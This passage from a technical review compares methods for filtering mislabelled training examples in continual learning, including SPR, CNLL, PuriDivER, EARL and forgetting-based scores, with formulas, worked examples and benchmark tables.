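To classify new pictures, SPR copies the main network, adds an output layer and trains it on the labels in the purified buffer.

A picture's centrality is high if it resembles other pictures with high centrality. For picture v,

c_v = (1/λ) Σ_u a_vu c_u

where a_vu is the similarity between pictures v and u, and λ is a constant. Suppose four pictures are labelled "dog". Three are dogs, with a similarity of 0.8 to one another, and the fourth is a bird, with a similarity of 0.1 to each dog. Solving the equation gives the bird about 19% of the centrality of each dog. SPR also repeats the calculation on several random versions of the graph, in which weak links usually disappear, and averages the results.

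Because the expert never trains on labels, it cannot memorise wrong ones, and a new class does not start at a disadvantage. SPR relies on the clean pictures forming the largest cluster among those with the same label, which fails for classes whose pictures don't look alike. On WebVision's "Spiral" class, SPR scored 9.0%, compared with 23.2% for a version that stored examples at random. On the "Frog" class, SPR was slightly better, at 55.0% to 52.4%.

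SPR also needs a lot of computation. While a picture is in the delay buffer, the expert trains on it for 4,000 epochs and the main network for another 3,000. The filter also lowers accuracy slightly when all the labels are correct, from 47.4% to 44.3% on clean CIFAR-10.

### CNLL: the small-loss criterion on a delay buffer

*CNLL* (Karim, Khalid and colleagues, 2022) returned to filtering by loss. It also fills a delay buffer of 500 pictures, but it trains on them with their labels for only 30 epochs, at a low learning rate meant to limit memorisation. It then treats every example with a below-average loss as clean. The rest stay in training without their labels, much as in DivideMix.

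Using the average loss as the cut-off adapts the filter to the data without requiring the noise rate. If clean examples have a loss of 0.2, mislabelled ones have a loss of 1.0 and the noise rate is 40%, the cut-off is 0.52, which separates the two groups. But unless all the losses are equal, some examples are always above average, so the method removes labels even when every label is correct.

CNLL has a partial remedy for the problem of new classes. It measures loss as the squared difference between the label and the predicted probabilities, and ignores predictions for classes that are not in the delay buffer:

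loss = Σ_j (y_j − m_j p_j)²

Here y_j is 1 for the assigned class and 0 for the others, p_j is the probability of class j, and the mask m_j is 1 if class j is in the buffer and 0 otherwise. When ships and trucks arrive, the network may still give "bird" a high probability, but this adds nothing to the loss.

Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *NLOCL*, object that the mask can hide useful evidence. Their own mask removes only classes the network has not yet learned. The difference would matter if, for example, the current task contained ships and trucks and a bird were labelled "ship".

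| Picture labelled "ship" | Bird | Dog | Ship | Truck | Loss, CNLL mask | Loss, NLOCL mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 1.16 |
| Bird | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.91 | 1.63 |

The four middle columns are predicted probabilities, and the NLOCL losses leave out a constant factor of one half. The losses for the clean and mislabelled pictures differ by 0.09 with the first mask and 0.47 with the second. The second mask has the opposite weakness, because the clean picture would get the same high loss as the mislabelled one if the network were just as confident that the ship was a bird.

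Karim and colleagues do not report results without the mask, so it is unclear how much it contributes.

### The nearest test of AUM

None of the studies discussed here computed AUM in a single pass. The closest test is by Kim and colleagues, who ran AUM and the cross-validation filter INCV on the contents of the delay buffer. For AUM, they trained for 150 epochs on a few hundred images, so they tested it on small datasets rather than in a single pass.

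They report what share of the noise each filter removed. The table shows those figures for CIFAR-10 converted into buffer purity, along with CNLL's result on a buffer of the same size. The "no filter" column is the purity that random selection would give.

| Noise | No filter | INCV | AUM | SPR | CNLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, 20% | 80% | 84% | 87% | 95% | 97% |
| Symmetric, 40% | 60% | 67% | 70% | 88% | 92% |
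| Symmetric, 60% | 40% | 46% | 47% | 73% | 80% |
| Asymmetric, 20% | 80% | 87% | 89% | 94% | 96% |
| Asymmetric, 40% | 60% | 72% | 72% | 84% | 89% |

AUM did only a little better than random selection, whereas its precision and recall were both above 90% on the full CIFAR-10 dataset with 40% symmetric noise. Kim and colleagues conclude that filters based on training dynamics are not viable on so little data.

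CNLL's results contradict that explanation, at least in its general form. CNLL also judges labels by training dynamics, and it reached 92% purity where AUM reached 70%, so a small buffer cannot be the whole reason for AUM's failure. On CIFAR-100, Kim and colleagues used a buffer of 5,000 pictures, and AUM still removed only 33.5% of the errors at 20% random noise and 13.9% at 60%. On CIFAR-10, with a buffer of 500, it removed 36.0% and 11.7%. CIFAR-100 is a harder dataset, so this is not a clean test of buffer size, but the comparison doesn't suggest that size was the main problem.

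The training settings may have mattered more. Kim and colleagues used settings close to those of the original AUM paper, with a learning rate of 0.1, which CNLL's warm-up cuts to 0.001. A network that trains on 500 pictures for 150 epochs has many chances to memorise them. It also takes only about 1,200 steps, compared with over 100,000 in the original CIFAR-10 test, so it may learn few features that carry over from one picture to another. CNLL's network, by contrast, keeps what it has learned from earlier buffers.

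AUM may also miss errors because the true class is absent from the buffer. On fixed data, AUM did worse with asymmetric noise than with symmetric noise, but in these buffers it did better with asymmetric noise. On MNIST with 20% noise, it removed 30.0% of the asymmetric errors and only 7.0% of the symmetric ones. Kim and colleagues built the asymmetric tasks from pairs of classes that people confuse, such as cats and dogs, so a cat labelled "dog" shared its buffer with correctly labelled cats. With symmetric noise, most mislabelled pictures came from classes in other tasks. The CIFAR-100 results only partly fit this explanation. When Kim and colleagues confined the errors to classes in the same task, AUM removed more of them at 60% noise (32.4%) but fewer at 20% (25.0%).

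### PuriDivER: low loss and variety

Selecting only low-loss examples can fill a memory with near-duplicates. Bang and colleagues therefore developed PuriDivER, which scores each example on both its loss and its similarity to the examples already stored under the same label:

score = (1 − α) × loss + α × average similarity

When a new example arrives, PuriDivER adds it to the memory and then removes the example with the highest score. It recomputes the scores at each update, which keeps them from going stale but takes more time. The weight on variety, α, is 0.5 when the average loss of the current mini-batch is 1 or less, and 0.5 divided by that average when it is higher. Low loss therefore counts for more than variety when the average loss is high, as it is early in training or with heavy noise.

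Suppose the average loss is 2, so α is 0.25. A typical dog is then more likely to be removed than an unusual one, even though the typical dog's loss is lower.

| Example labelled "dog" | Loss | Average similarity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical dog | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.38 |
| Unusual dog | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.33 |
| Bird | 2.5 | 0.1 | 1.90 |

The balance is sensitive to α. In tests with a fixed α on CIFAR-10 with 20% symmetric noise, the memory was over 95% clean for values up to 0.5. At 0.6, purity dropped below 50%, and test accuracy fell from 60.5% to 29.5%.

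The stream passes only once, but after each task the network trains on the memory for 256 epochs. During this stage, PuriDivER uses a mixture model to divide the memory into clean and suspicious examples. It corrects the suspicious labels when the network is confident and otherwise ignores them. The table shows final test accuracy with a memory of 500 examples for CIFAR-10 and 2,000 for CIFAR-100, both with symmetric noise. The middle rows show reservoir sampling combined with filters designed for fixed data.

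| Method | CIFAR-10, 20% | CIFAR-10, 40% | CIFAR-10, 60% | CIFAR-100, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reservoir sampling | 54.5% | 39.2% | 28.7% | 19.3% |
| With Co-teaching | 56.1% | 39.8% | 30.5% | 22.0% |
| With DivideMix | 56.1% | 43.7% | 35.1% | 23.1% |
| PuriDivER, selection only | 61.8% | 55.4% | 46.9% | 26.8% |
| PuriDivER, complete | 61.3% | 59.2% | 52.4% | 33.4% |

Co-teaching and DivideMix helped much less here than they do on fixed data. On two datasets with real web noise, adding DivideMix lowered accuracy, from 18.4% to 11.7% on WebVision and from 11.6% to 7.3% on Food-101N. Bang and colleagues attribute this to the small memory, which leaves too few apparently clean examples to train on.

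On CIFAR-10, most of PuriDivER's gain came from choosing which examples to store. With 40% noise, this selection raised accuracy by 16.2 points, and the later corrections added 3.8. The small-loss criterion can therefore be useful in a stream, at least when it is used to choose which examples enter the memory and something else keeps those examples varied.

These streams avoid the problem of new classes because every class appears in every task and only the proportions change. Under PuriDivER's formula, a correctly labelled ship with a loss of 4.6 would be the first example removed from a memory full of familiar birds and dogs. In a supplementary test, Bang and colleagues used the same kind of CIFAR-10 stream as Kim and colleagues, with two new classes in each task. The table compares the results with those of SPR, CNLL and reservoir sampling without a filter.

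| Noise | No filter | SPR | PuriDivER | CNLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, 20% | 19.6% | 43.9% | 61.2% | 68.7% |
| Symmetric, 40% | 18.5% | 43.0% | 60.9% | 65.1% |
| Symmetric, 60% | 16.8% | 40.0% | 56.0% | 52.8% |
| Asymmetric, 40% | 25.2% | 43.9% | 46.4% | 59.3% |

PuriDivER still worked when new classes arrived, so the inversion may indeed be brief. The ranking of the methods is less certain because their memory sizes differ. Bang and colleagues gave PuriDivER a memory of 1,000 examples to match SPR's two buffers of 500. CNLL uses a delay buffer, a clean buffer and a noisy buffer that hold 2,000 examples in total, plus replay buffers with no fixed size.

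### Reducible loss

A second model can help to distinguish an example that is new from one that is mislabelled. Mindermann and colleagues proposed a method based on this idea in 2022. It compares the loss of the network in training with that of a model trained on separate, held-out data:

reducible loss = loss of the current network − loss of the held-out model

The method selects examples with a high reducible loss, meaning those the current network gets wrong but could learn. The table uses the ships and birds again, with assumed probabilities from the held-out model of 0.90 for the true class and 0.01 for a wrong label.

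| Picture | Label | Current network | Held-out model | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship | ship | 4.6 | 0.1 | 4.5 |
| Ship | bird | 0.7 | 4.6 | −3.9 |
| Bird | ship | 4.6 | 4.6 | 0.0 |
| Bird | bird | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

The correctly labelled ship now ranks first and the ship labelled "bird" last, which reverses the order that the small-loss criterion gave. One reading from each model is enough. However, the last two rows are tied, even though only one of them has a wrong label. Reducible loss estimates how much the network can still learn from an example, so a clean example that it has already learned scores no better than some mislabelled ones. Reducible loss is therefore better suited to choosing training examples than to finding label errors.

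The held-out model also has to recognise ships before the current network does. In a stream, that requires having held-out data for each new class in advance. If those data contained the same systematic label errors, the model would learn to treat those errors as correct labels.

*EARL* (Millunzi, Bonicelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for continual learning called CSReL. It again uses comparison with a held-out model, here to estimate how much the network would improve if a candidate were added to the replay buffer. This favours informative examples and tends to exclude mislabelled ones.

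### Newer methods

SPR, CNLL and PuriDivER can all mishandle a picture whose true class has not yet appeared in the stream. For example, a picture of a cat may arrive labelled "ship" before the task on cats has begun. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Prototypes as Anchors*, argue that earlier methods assign such a picture to a class already seen, which adds a new error. The same happens with pictures that belong to none of the classes.

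Their method, PAA, accepts incoming labels and looks for errors only in the memory. It computes a prototype for each class by averaging the features of all stored pictures with that label. It treats the labels of pictures close to their own prototype as correct. It relabels the remaining pictures that have close neighbours in the memory and discards the others, because they may belong to an unknown class. Without this cleaning, accuracy on CIFAR-100 with 20% symmetric noise fell from 40.2% to 29.0%.

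To test how methods handle unknown classes, Shao-Yuan Li and colleagues left the images from 20 CIFAR-100 classes with no correct label and corrupted 20% of the other labels. An improved version of PAA scored 38.2%, compared with 30.1% for CNLL and 28.9% for PuriDivER. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet with 40% symmetric noise, it led CNLL by less, scoring 20.4% to CNLL's 17.3%.

Their comparison on ordinary CIFAR-100 is less reliable. The paper describes five tasks of 20 classes and reports rerunning the baselines under the same conditions. Yet its figures for SPR and CNLL are identical to those in the CNLL paper, which used 20 tasks of five classes.

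Two other recent methods also rely on the structure of the data. *ErrorEraser* (2025) uses an estimate of how densely the data are distributed to find examples that are probably mislabelled, then tries to erase what the network learned from them. *CARES* (2026) chooses replay examples that cover each class well, without using the outputs of the network being trained. Scores that do not depend on the network cannot become outdated as it changes. On Tiny ImageNet split into tasks, *CARES* had the highest final accuracy of the methods compared, with and without label noise. But examples that cover a class well can still include wrong labels, so high final accuracy does not show that the stored labels are clean.

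### Does the loss gap survive a single pass?

Millunzi and colleagues take almost the opposite view to Kim and colleagues. They argue that the small-loss criterion works in online continual learning because the network never trains long enough to memorise wrong labels. On CIFAR-100 with 40% symmetric noise, clean and mislabelled examples still had clearly different losses after one epoch, but accuracy was only 13.4%. After fifty epochs, the loss gap was smaller and accuracy was higher, though they don't report the figure. In their main experiments, training on all the tasks together with the same noise rate reached 38.5% accuracy.

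Millunzi and colleagues see this as a reason to study training with several epochs per task, since filtering labels helps little if the network has barely learned anything.

The two positions are compatible because they concern different situations. Millunzi and colleagues measured losses while a network made a single pass through a large dataset. Kim and colleagues tested filters that relied on repeated training on a few hundred pictures. A network could have a useful loss gap after 50,000 examples even if AUM fails on a buffer of 500.

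A gap in average loss may also be hard to use. If accuracy on the clean training pictures was also about 13.4%, the network misclassified roughly 87% of them. A filter that flagged every picture with a negative margin would flag those clean pictures and nearly all of the mislabelled ones. Its precision would be about 43%, hardly better than the 40% from flagging pictures at random. Ranking the pictures by loss might work much better, but the averages don't show how much the two groups' losses overlap.

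Shao-Yuan Li and colleagues write that a model that has trained on each example only once is slow to fit wrong labels but also has difficulty detecting them reliably. PAA therefore checks labels only after the examples are in the memory.

CNLL and PuriDivER show that low loss can identify clean examples even when only a few hundred pictures are available at a time, so small buffers do not rule out using training dynamics. But both methods train on those pictures for dozens or hundreds of epochs, so their success doesn't show that seeing each example once is enough.

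Pre-trained networks might need fewer passes. In the label-swap audit study, a pre-trained network's loss was already a good guide to wrong labels after two epochs, but that network trained on shuffled data with every class present. Pre-trained features also don't always help. When Kim and colleagues replaced the expert's features in SPR with those of a network pre-trained on ImageNet, the purified buffer was slightly noisier than the stream at noise rates of 20% and 40%.

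## Why does the filter fail on replayed examples, and can forgetting restore it?

Offline continual learning allows many epochs on each task, so a filter can again follow an example's loss over time. This works for incoming data, but a network memorises the examples in its replay buffer too quickly for their losses to help much in identifying wrong labels. In *May the Forgetting Be with You*, Millunzi, Bonicelli and colleagues (2024) proposed letting the network partly forget the stored examples and discarding the ones it forgets fastest. Their 2026 method, EARL, extends this approach.

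### The loss gap disappears in the buffer

Millunzi and colleagues split CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes each, with 40% of the labels wrong at random. They filled the buffer by reservoir sampling and tracked the losses during the second task. The loss gap for incoming pictures peaked after the first few epochs and then shrank, much as it does on fixed data. The gap for pictures in the buffer stayed close to zero throughout.

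The filter fails on replayed examples mainly because the network trains on them so often. Each training step used 32 incoming pictures and 32 stored ones. A task has 10,000 pictures, so one epoch takes about 313 steps and draws about 10,000 pictures from the buffer. If the buffer holds 500, the network trains on each of them about 20 times per epoch, but only once on each incoming picture. A stored bird labelled "dog" therefore gets more training in three epochs than an incoming picture gets in all 50. A small set is also easier to memorise, as the one-step calculation with 20 examples showed. With 2,000 stored pictures, the network would train on each one about five times per epoch, which should delay memorisation but not prevent it.

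Averaging over epochs doesn't solve this, because most of the margins in a stored example's AUM would be large and positive, recorded after the network had memorised it. A loss recorded when the example arrived would still be informative, but it would soon be out of date, as in a single-pass stream.

Millunzi and colleagues suggest that the filter also fails because a network starts each new task with features it learned on earlier ones, so it adapts faster and the loss gap closes sooner, as it does for pre-trained networks on fixed data.

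### Pausing replay

The proposed repair alternates between two kinds of epoch:

1. Train for one epoch on the incoming data and the buffer together, without changing what the buffer contains.
2. Save the network's weights.
3. Train for one epoch on the incoming data alone. The network begins to forget the stored examples.
4. During this forgetting epoch, use the losses to decide which examples enter and leave the buffer.
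5. Restore the saved weights and return to step 1.

When Millunzi and colleagues paused replay in the CIFAR-10 experiment, the loss on clean pictures from the first task stayed low, while the loss on mislabelled ones rose sharply, so the small-loss criterion could separate the two again.

EARL uses forgetting only as a test. It then restores the weights to their state before the pause, so the network doesn't have to relearn anything. *Fortuitous Forgetting in Connectionist Networks* (2022) describes a different use of forgetting, called forget-and-relearn, in which training repeatedly lowers a network's accuracy on the training data and then lets it relearn the data.

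Millunzi and colleagues also report that the loss gap persisted after replay resumed. This is hard to explain if the weights were restored exactly, because the pause could then affect later training only by changing the buffer's contents.

### Which examples enter and leave

EARL filters new examples with a strict version of the small-loss criterion, rejecting the 75% of each mini-batch with the highest loss. At a 40% noise rate, about 19 examples in a mini-batch of 32 have correct labels, but only eight examples remain as candidates. EARL then uses reservoir sampling to choose which candidates to store.

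Rejecting so many clean examples is not wasteful here, because the network still trains on the whole task and the buffer has little space. When CIFAR-100 is split into ten tasks, each task has 5,000 pictures but ends up with only about 50 of the buffer's 500 places, so a quarter of the pictures is more than enough to choose from.

To make room in the buffer, EARL first chooses whether to remove an example from the current task or from an earlier one, in proportion to how many of each the buffer holds. Each group has its own removal rule. The losses in this table are invented.

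| Stored example | Loss before the pause | Loss after the pause | Chance of removal, if from the current task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical bird, labelled "bird" | 0.02 | 0.2 | 5% |
| Unusual bird, labelled "bird" | 0.03 | 0.8 | 20% |
| Bird, labelled "dog" | 0.04 | 3.0 | 75% |

EARL removes examples from the current task with probability proportional to their loss, so the mislabelled bird will probably be removed. For earlier tasks, it is more likely to remove examples with a low loss, on the assumption that any wrong labels have already been removed and that a high loss now indicates an unusual example worth keeping for variety.

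If the same three examples came from an earlier task, the typical bird would be the most likely to be removed and the mislabelled bird the least likely. A mislabelled example that isn't removed during its own task is therefore protected from removal for the rest of training. Millunzi and colleagues accept that a few such errors will remain.

The formula for earlier tasks is also worth checking for anyone reimplementing the method. It scores each example as its negative loss, then divides by the sum of the scores. The minus signs cancel, so high-loss examples would be the most likely to be removed, which is the opposite of the stated rule.

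The strict entry rule matters a lot. Millunzi and colleagues varied the share of each mini-batch that EARL rejects, using CIFAR-100 and 2,000 stored examples. In the last row, a two-Gaussian mixture model replaces the fixed share.

| Share rejected | Accuracy, 40% noise | Buffer purity | Accuracy, 60% noise | Buffer purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27.0% | 65% | 15.3% | 44% |
| 25% | 32.0% | 75% | 17.4% | 49% |
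| 50% | 36.9% | 86% | 20.7% | 61% |
| 75% | 40.4% | 98% | 26.3% | 87% |
| 90% | 39.4% | 98% | 30.7% | 90% |
| Mixture model | 32.4% | 73% | 18.6% | 52% |

In the first row, EARL still pauses replay and applies its removal rules, but the buffer is only about five points cleaner than a random selection. Forgetting does little to clean the buffer unless the entry rule also keeps most wrong labels out.

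### Second-split forgetting

In *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) introduced the idea that networks forget wrong labels before correct ones. They divide a dataset at random into two halves, train a network on the first half until it fits every label, then continue training on the second half alone. An example's forgetting time is the second-stage epoch after which the network never again predicts its assigned label. A short forgetting time suggests that the label is wrong.

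Maini and colleagues mislabelled 10% of the examples in both halves and compared several scores. The table shows how often each score ranked a mislabelled example as more suspicious than a clean one. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Dataset | Average confidence in the label during training | Number of epochs classified correctly | Forgetting time | Learning and forgetting times combined |
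|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette | 78.6% | 91.2% | 93.1% | 95.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.7% | 90.0% | 93.8% | 95.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 86.0% | 89.9% | 86.5% | 92.6% |

Average confidence is the score closest to AUM, since it averages the probability of the assigned label over training. It was slightly better than forgetting time on CIFAR-10 and much worse on Imagenette. The combined score was best on all three datasets, so forgetting adds evidence that the first stage of training does not provide.

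The method also works on text. When Maini and colleagues fine-tuned the language model BERT on film reviews, the sentences it forgot by the third epoch included "Lacks depth", mislabelled as positive.

Forgetting time may be most useful for rare examples, which loss-based filters often reject by mistake. To test this, Maini and colleagues built a 20-class version of CIFAR-100 in which each class combined five kinds of object, with 32 to 500 pictures of each kind. The network learned the rare kinds later, but how soon it forgot an example depended little on the rarity of its kind.

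The method depends on the size of the training steps. A large network can learn the second half without forgetting anything from the first if the steps are very small, but it may forget almost everything if they are very large.

### Why a network might forget wrong labels first

Maini and colleagues also analysed a linear classifier with two classes. Each class contains several groups, and the members of a group share a direction μ that is orthogonal to every other group's direction. The second half of the data contains no mislabelled examples and no members of the rare groups in the first half.

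Each gradient step adds a multiple of every second-half input to the weights, with the sign of its label. In simplified form, suppose the second half contains m birds and each contributes with weight c. Leaving out random terms, the margins of examples from the first half change as follows:

- a correctly labelled bird: +cm|μ|²
- a mislabelled bird: −cm|μ|²
- a member of a rare group: about 0

Every correctly labelled bird in the second half pushes the network's prediction for the mislabelled bird back towards "bird". The second half has no systematic effect on the prediction for the rare example, which drifts at random, so the network remembers that example's label for longer. Maini and colleagues prove that, with high probability, there is an intermediate time when the network has forgotten the mislabelled example but not the rare one. If training continues forever, the network forgets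 both.

A noisy stream breaks the assumption that the later data are clean. In this simplified calculation, if a share τ of the later labels is wrong, the push on the mislabelled bird is multiplied by 1 − 2τ. It is 80% as strong with 10% noise and 20% as strong with 40% noise. The effect should therefore be slower but still present, which is consistent with the experiments. Maini and colleagues could still detect mislabelled examples with 10% noise in the second half of their data, and Millunzi and colleagues found that networks still forgot mislabelled examples earlier than clean ones on CIFAR-100 with 40% random noise.

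Networks forgot random wrong labels after about 16 epochs, but took about 39 to forget wrong labels assigned by CLIP, an image-and-text model. EARL pauses replay for only one epoch at a time. An example's loss can rise well before its predicted class changes, so a pause may not need to last 16 epochs, but one epoch could be too short to expose plausible errors such as CLIP's.

New classes depart from the theory more seriously than noise does. The mislabelled bird's prediction changes quickly because the second half contains other birds. If the next task is ships and trucks, m is zero. Under the theory, the mislabelled bird is then like a rare example, and there is no reason to expect the network to forget it especially fast.

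For examples from the current task, the incoming data does include other birds, but it also still includes the stored bird with its wrong label. Pausing replay therefore only reduces how often the model trains on that bird, from about 21 times per epoch to once.

The theorem therefore doesn't explain EARL's results in either case. A more likely explanation for old tasks is that a memorised label depends on details of one picture, and changes to the weights easily disturb the network's response to those details. The prediction for a typical bird depends on features that many birds share, and its margin may be larger, so it would have to shrink further before the prediction changed.

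The loss function probably helps too. Millunzi and colleagues built their method on ER-ACE, a replay method whose loss on incoming pictures compares only the current classes. Learning about ships then does not directly push down the "bird" logit, so the model should forget clean birds less during a pause. Replacing this loss with ordinary cross-entropy lowered accuracy at 60% noise from 26.3% to 22.0%.

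### How much EARL improves accuracy

The table shows final accuracy with 500 stored examples, averaged over three runs. CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-100N had ten tasks and ANIMAL-10N had five, with 50 epochs per task. "Joint training" means ordinary training on all the tasks at once, with the same wrong labels.

| Labels | Share wrong | PuriDivER | ER-ACE | ER-ACE with EARL | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
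| CIFAR-100, random errors | 40% | 8.2% | 12.6% | 27.9% | 38.5% |
| CIFAR-100N, human errors | 40.2% | 10.1% | 25.5% | 30.7% | 47.7% |
| CIFAR-100, labelled by CLIP | 35.3% | 11.1% | 30.5% | 33.2% | 55.2% |
| ANIMAL-10N, web pictures | 8% | 13.7% | 31.9% | 34.2% | 57.4% |

EARL more than doubled accuracy with random errors, but added only two to five points with the more realistic kinds. The human errors in CIFAR-100N did much less damage to plain replay than random errors did, even though about 40% of the labels are wrong in both cases, so a filter had less to recover. Human errors are probably also harder to detect by forgetting, as the slow forgetting of CLIP's errors suggests.

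With 2,000 stored examples and random label errors, EARL raised accuracy from 22.2% to 40.4%, slightly above joint training. Joint training is not a true upper limit here because it trains on every wrong label without a filter. On CIFAR-100N, EARL raised accuracy by 3.8 points with the larger buffer.

Millunzi and colleagues also varied the amount of random noise, again with 2,000 stored examples. Without added noise, EARL scored 49.8% and plain ER-ACE 50.1%. EARL led by 1.0 point at 5% noise, 4.2 points at 10% and 13.2 points at 20%. When 40% of the labels were wrong but the errors stayed among similar classes, EARL raised accuracy from 20.9% to 30.3%. This gain was smaller than the gain with random errors at the same rate.

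The gains extend to pre-trained networks. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, a vision transformer with 500 stored examples and 40% random noise rose from 76.4% to 93.6%, compared with 96.9% for joint training on clean labels. On images of skin lesions, the improvement was smaller, from 52.2% to 56.0%, compared with 78.3% for joint training on clean labels.

Another experiment used six text tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Three of the tasks came from the GLUE benchmark. With 5,000 stored examples and 40% of labels flipped at random, EARL raised buffer purity from 0.64 to 0.90 and accuracy from 54.9% to 63.0%. With 20% noise, purity rose from 0.83 to 0.98 and accuracy from 64.4% to 69.6%.

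EARL has two main drawbacks. It needs known task boundaries, because its removal rules treat current and earlier tasks differently, and many real streams have no such boundaries. It also discards what the network learns in every forgetting epoch, so only half of the epochs contribute to the final network. Keeping as many useful epochs as ordinary replay would take twice as many epochs in total. Millunzi and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why EARL loses a little accuracy when there is no label noise.

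### Is forgetting responsible for the gain?

EARL combines a strict entry rule, a two-part removal rule and pauses in replay, so its total gain doesn't show how much the pauses contribute. Millunzi and colleagues added the parts one at a time on CIFAR-100 with 60% random noise and 2,000 stored examples.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ER-ACE | 11.7% |
| With the entry rule | 20.0% |
| With the entry rule and removal rules | 21.7% |
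| With the entry rule and pauses | 24.2% |
| With all three | 26.3% |

The entry rule alone provided more than half of the gain. Pausing replay added four to five points, with or without the removal rules.

On human labels, the pauses contributed even less. With 500 stored examples from CIFAR-100N, Millunzi and colleagues found that the same selection rules scored 31.3% with pauses and 29.8% without. With 2,000 examples, the scores were 38.8% and 38.0%. Herding, an older method that stores the examples closest to the average features of their class, scored 30.1% with 500 examples and no pauses. On realistic errors, most of the benefit seems to come from choosing stored examples well, which doesn't require induced forgetting.

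A simpler remedy is to choose examples before the loss gap closes. PuriDivER was designed for a single pass and performs badly if it keeps using loss to update its memory over many epochs, so Millunzi and colleagues also tested a version that stops updating the memory after the first epoch of each task. The table compares the methods on CIFAR-100 with 2,000 stored examples.

| Noise | PuriDivER | PuriDivER, storing in the first epoch only | Alternate replay | Alternate replay, with extra training on the buffer |
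|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, 20% | 27.5% | 41.3% | 44.3% | 46.1% |
| Symmetric, 40% | 24.4% | 37.6% | 38.6% | 40.3% |
| Symmetric, 60% | 17.8% | 27.2% | 26.3% | 34.8% |
| Asymmetric, 20% | 25.5% | 41.7% | 41.2% | 43.7% |
| Asymmetric, 40% | 18.8% | 30.2% | 29.3% | 32.6% |

This change in timing raised PuriDivER's accuracy by 9 to 16 points and brought it close to that of alternate replay. Both versions of PuriDivER include extra training on the buffer after each task, so the fairer comparison is with the last column, where alternate replay leads by 2 to 8 points.

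The results support the view that late losses are a poor guide to which labels are wrong, but they give weaker evidence that forgetting is needed to fix this. The main comparisons in the EARL paper leave out the improved PuriDivER, so the 8.2% in the earlier table greatly understates what a loss-based method can do if it stores examples at the right time.

Unlike the improved PuriDivER, EARL can correct its choices later in a task, which may be an advantage of pausing. EARL was also faster in a test on CIFAR-10, taking 1.5 hours in total compared with nearly 3, mostly because PuriDivER's extra training takes so long.

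### Comparing neighbouring examples

Some replay methods estimate which stored examples would have the largest rise in loss after the next training step, and rehearse those. This is risky if a rising loss often indicates a wrong label. A bird labelled "dog" might rank near the top, so the network would keep relearning the error.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Replay Through Spatial Coherence in Online Continual Learning*, address this with a method called SPHERE. It calculates how much each stored example's loss would rise after a step on the incoming data, then averages that rise with those of examples that have similar features:

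smoothed rise = (own rise + n × neighbours' average rise) / (1 + n)

Here n is the total weight of the neighbours, which is larger when more of them are close. Suppose n is 3 and the mislabelled bird's loss would rise by 2.0, while its neighbours' losses would fall by 0.1 on average. Its smoothed rise is then 0.43. If a typical bird's loss and its neighbours' losses would all rise by 0.8, its smoothed rise is also 0.8, so it gets more replay than the mislabelled bird.

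SPHERE then shifts replay towards regions where the smoothed rises are large, but penalises moving weight between dissimilar examples. It also spreads some replay evenly over the whole buffer.

SPHERE doesn't remove wrong labels, so its effect depends on the method it is added to. In a single pass over CIFAR-100 with 40% symmetric noise and 2,000 stored examples, it raised PuriDivER's accuracy from 37.2% to 39.1%. ER-ACE rose from 12.9% to 13.5%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. With 60% noise, PuriDivER gained 4.0 points and ER-ACE gained 2.3. With clean labels, ER-ACE did slightly worse with SPHERE.

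In the same test, a method based on Millunzi and colleagues' 2024 sampling rules scored 32.6% at 40% noise, below PuriDivER. The test allowed only a single pass through the data, so the method could not alternate whole epochs of learning and forgetting, and the result doesn't show whether the pauses help. It suggests that the best method depends on how many epochs are available.

Neighbours help only if they do not share the same labelling error. If annotators label most birds of one species as "dog", those birds will be close together and their losses will rise together, so SPHERE will treat the rise as forgetting and try to prevent it. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that systematic errors can remain. Comparing every pair of stored examples also takes more computation as the buffer grows.

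### Erasing errors by density

*ErrorEraser* tries to remove errors from the network itself and does not need a buffer. During each task, a second model learns how densely each label's examples are distributed in the network's feature space. The method treats examples in the sparsest regions as probably mislabelled.

To erase them, it gives the network an extra output for a made-up class, briefly trains the network to assign the suspicious examples to that class, and then deletes the output. AUM also assigns its threshold samples to a made-up class, but to set a cut-off rather than to change what the network has learned.

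On CIFAR-10 with 50% patterned noise in some tasks, *ErrorEraser* raised the accuracy of EWC, a method that protects important weights, from 65–69% to about 78%. The ranges reflect two measures of accuracy, one taken just after each task and the other at the end. EWC scored only 71–75% without any label noise, so removing errors cannot fully explain the gain. *ErrorEraser* also trains the classifier on features generated by the density model, which may itself improve accuracy.

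The improvement on WebVision, which has real labelling errors, was much smaller. With three continual learning methods, accuracy just after each task rose by 1.2 to 1.4 points, and final accuracy rose by 0.3 to 0.6 points. One task took about 70 seconds, compared with 40 for ordinary training, 700 for CNLL and 20,000 for SPR.

These tests used task-incremental learning, in which the network is told which task a picture belongs to. That is much easier than choosing among all the classes it has seen, so the accuracies are not comparable with EARL's. Low density is an imperfect sign of a wrong label, because a correctly labelled picture of a rare kind of bird will have few neighbours too. With heavy patterned noise, mislabelled examples may also form their own dense cluster.

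### When memorised examples are worth keeping

Some memorised examples are correctly labelled, though all these methods treat them as a problem. In *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?*, Kozal, Wasilewski and colleagues (2025) studied memorisation on data without added label noise. They used Feldman's memorisation score, which measures how much a network's prediction for an example depends on having trained on it. With few wrong labels in the data, a high score should mostly indicate a correctly labelled but unusual picture.

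Kozal and colleagues split CIFAR-100 into ten tasks, trained a network with 500 stored examples, and tracked its accuracy on pictures with high memorisation scores. Accuracy began close to 100% and dropped sharply after two more tasks. It stayed high when the network could train on all past data. They conclude that networks forget highly memorised examples faster than ordinary ones.

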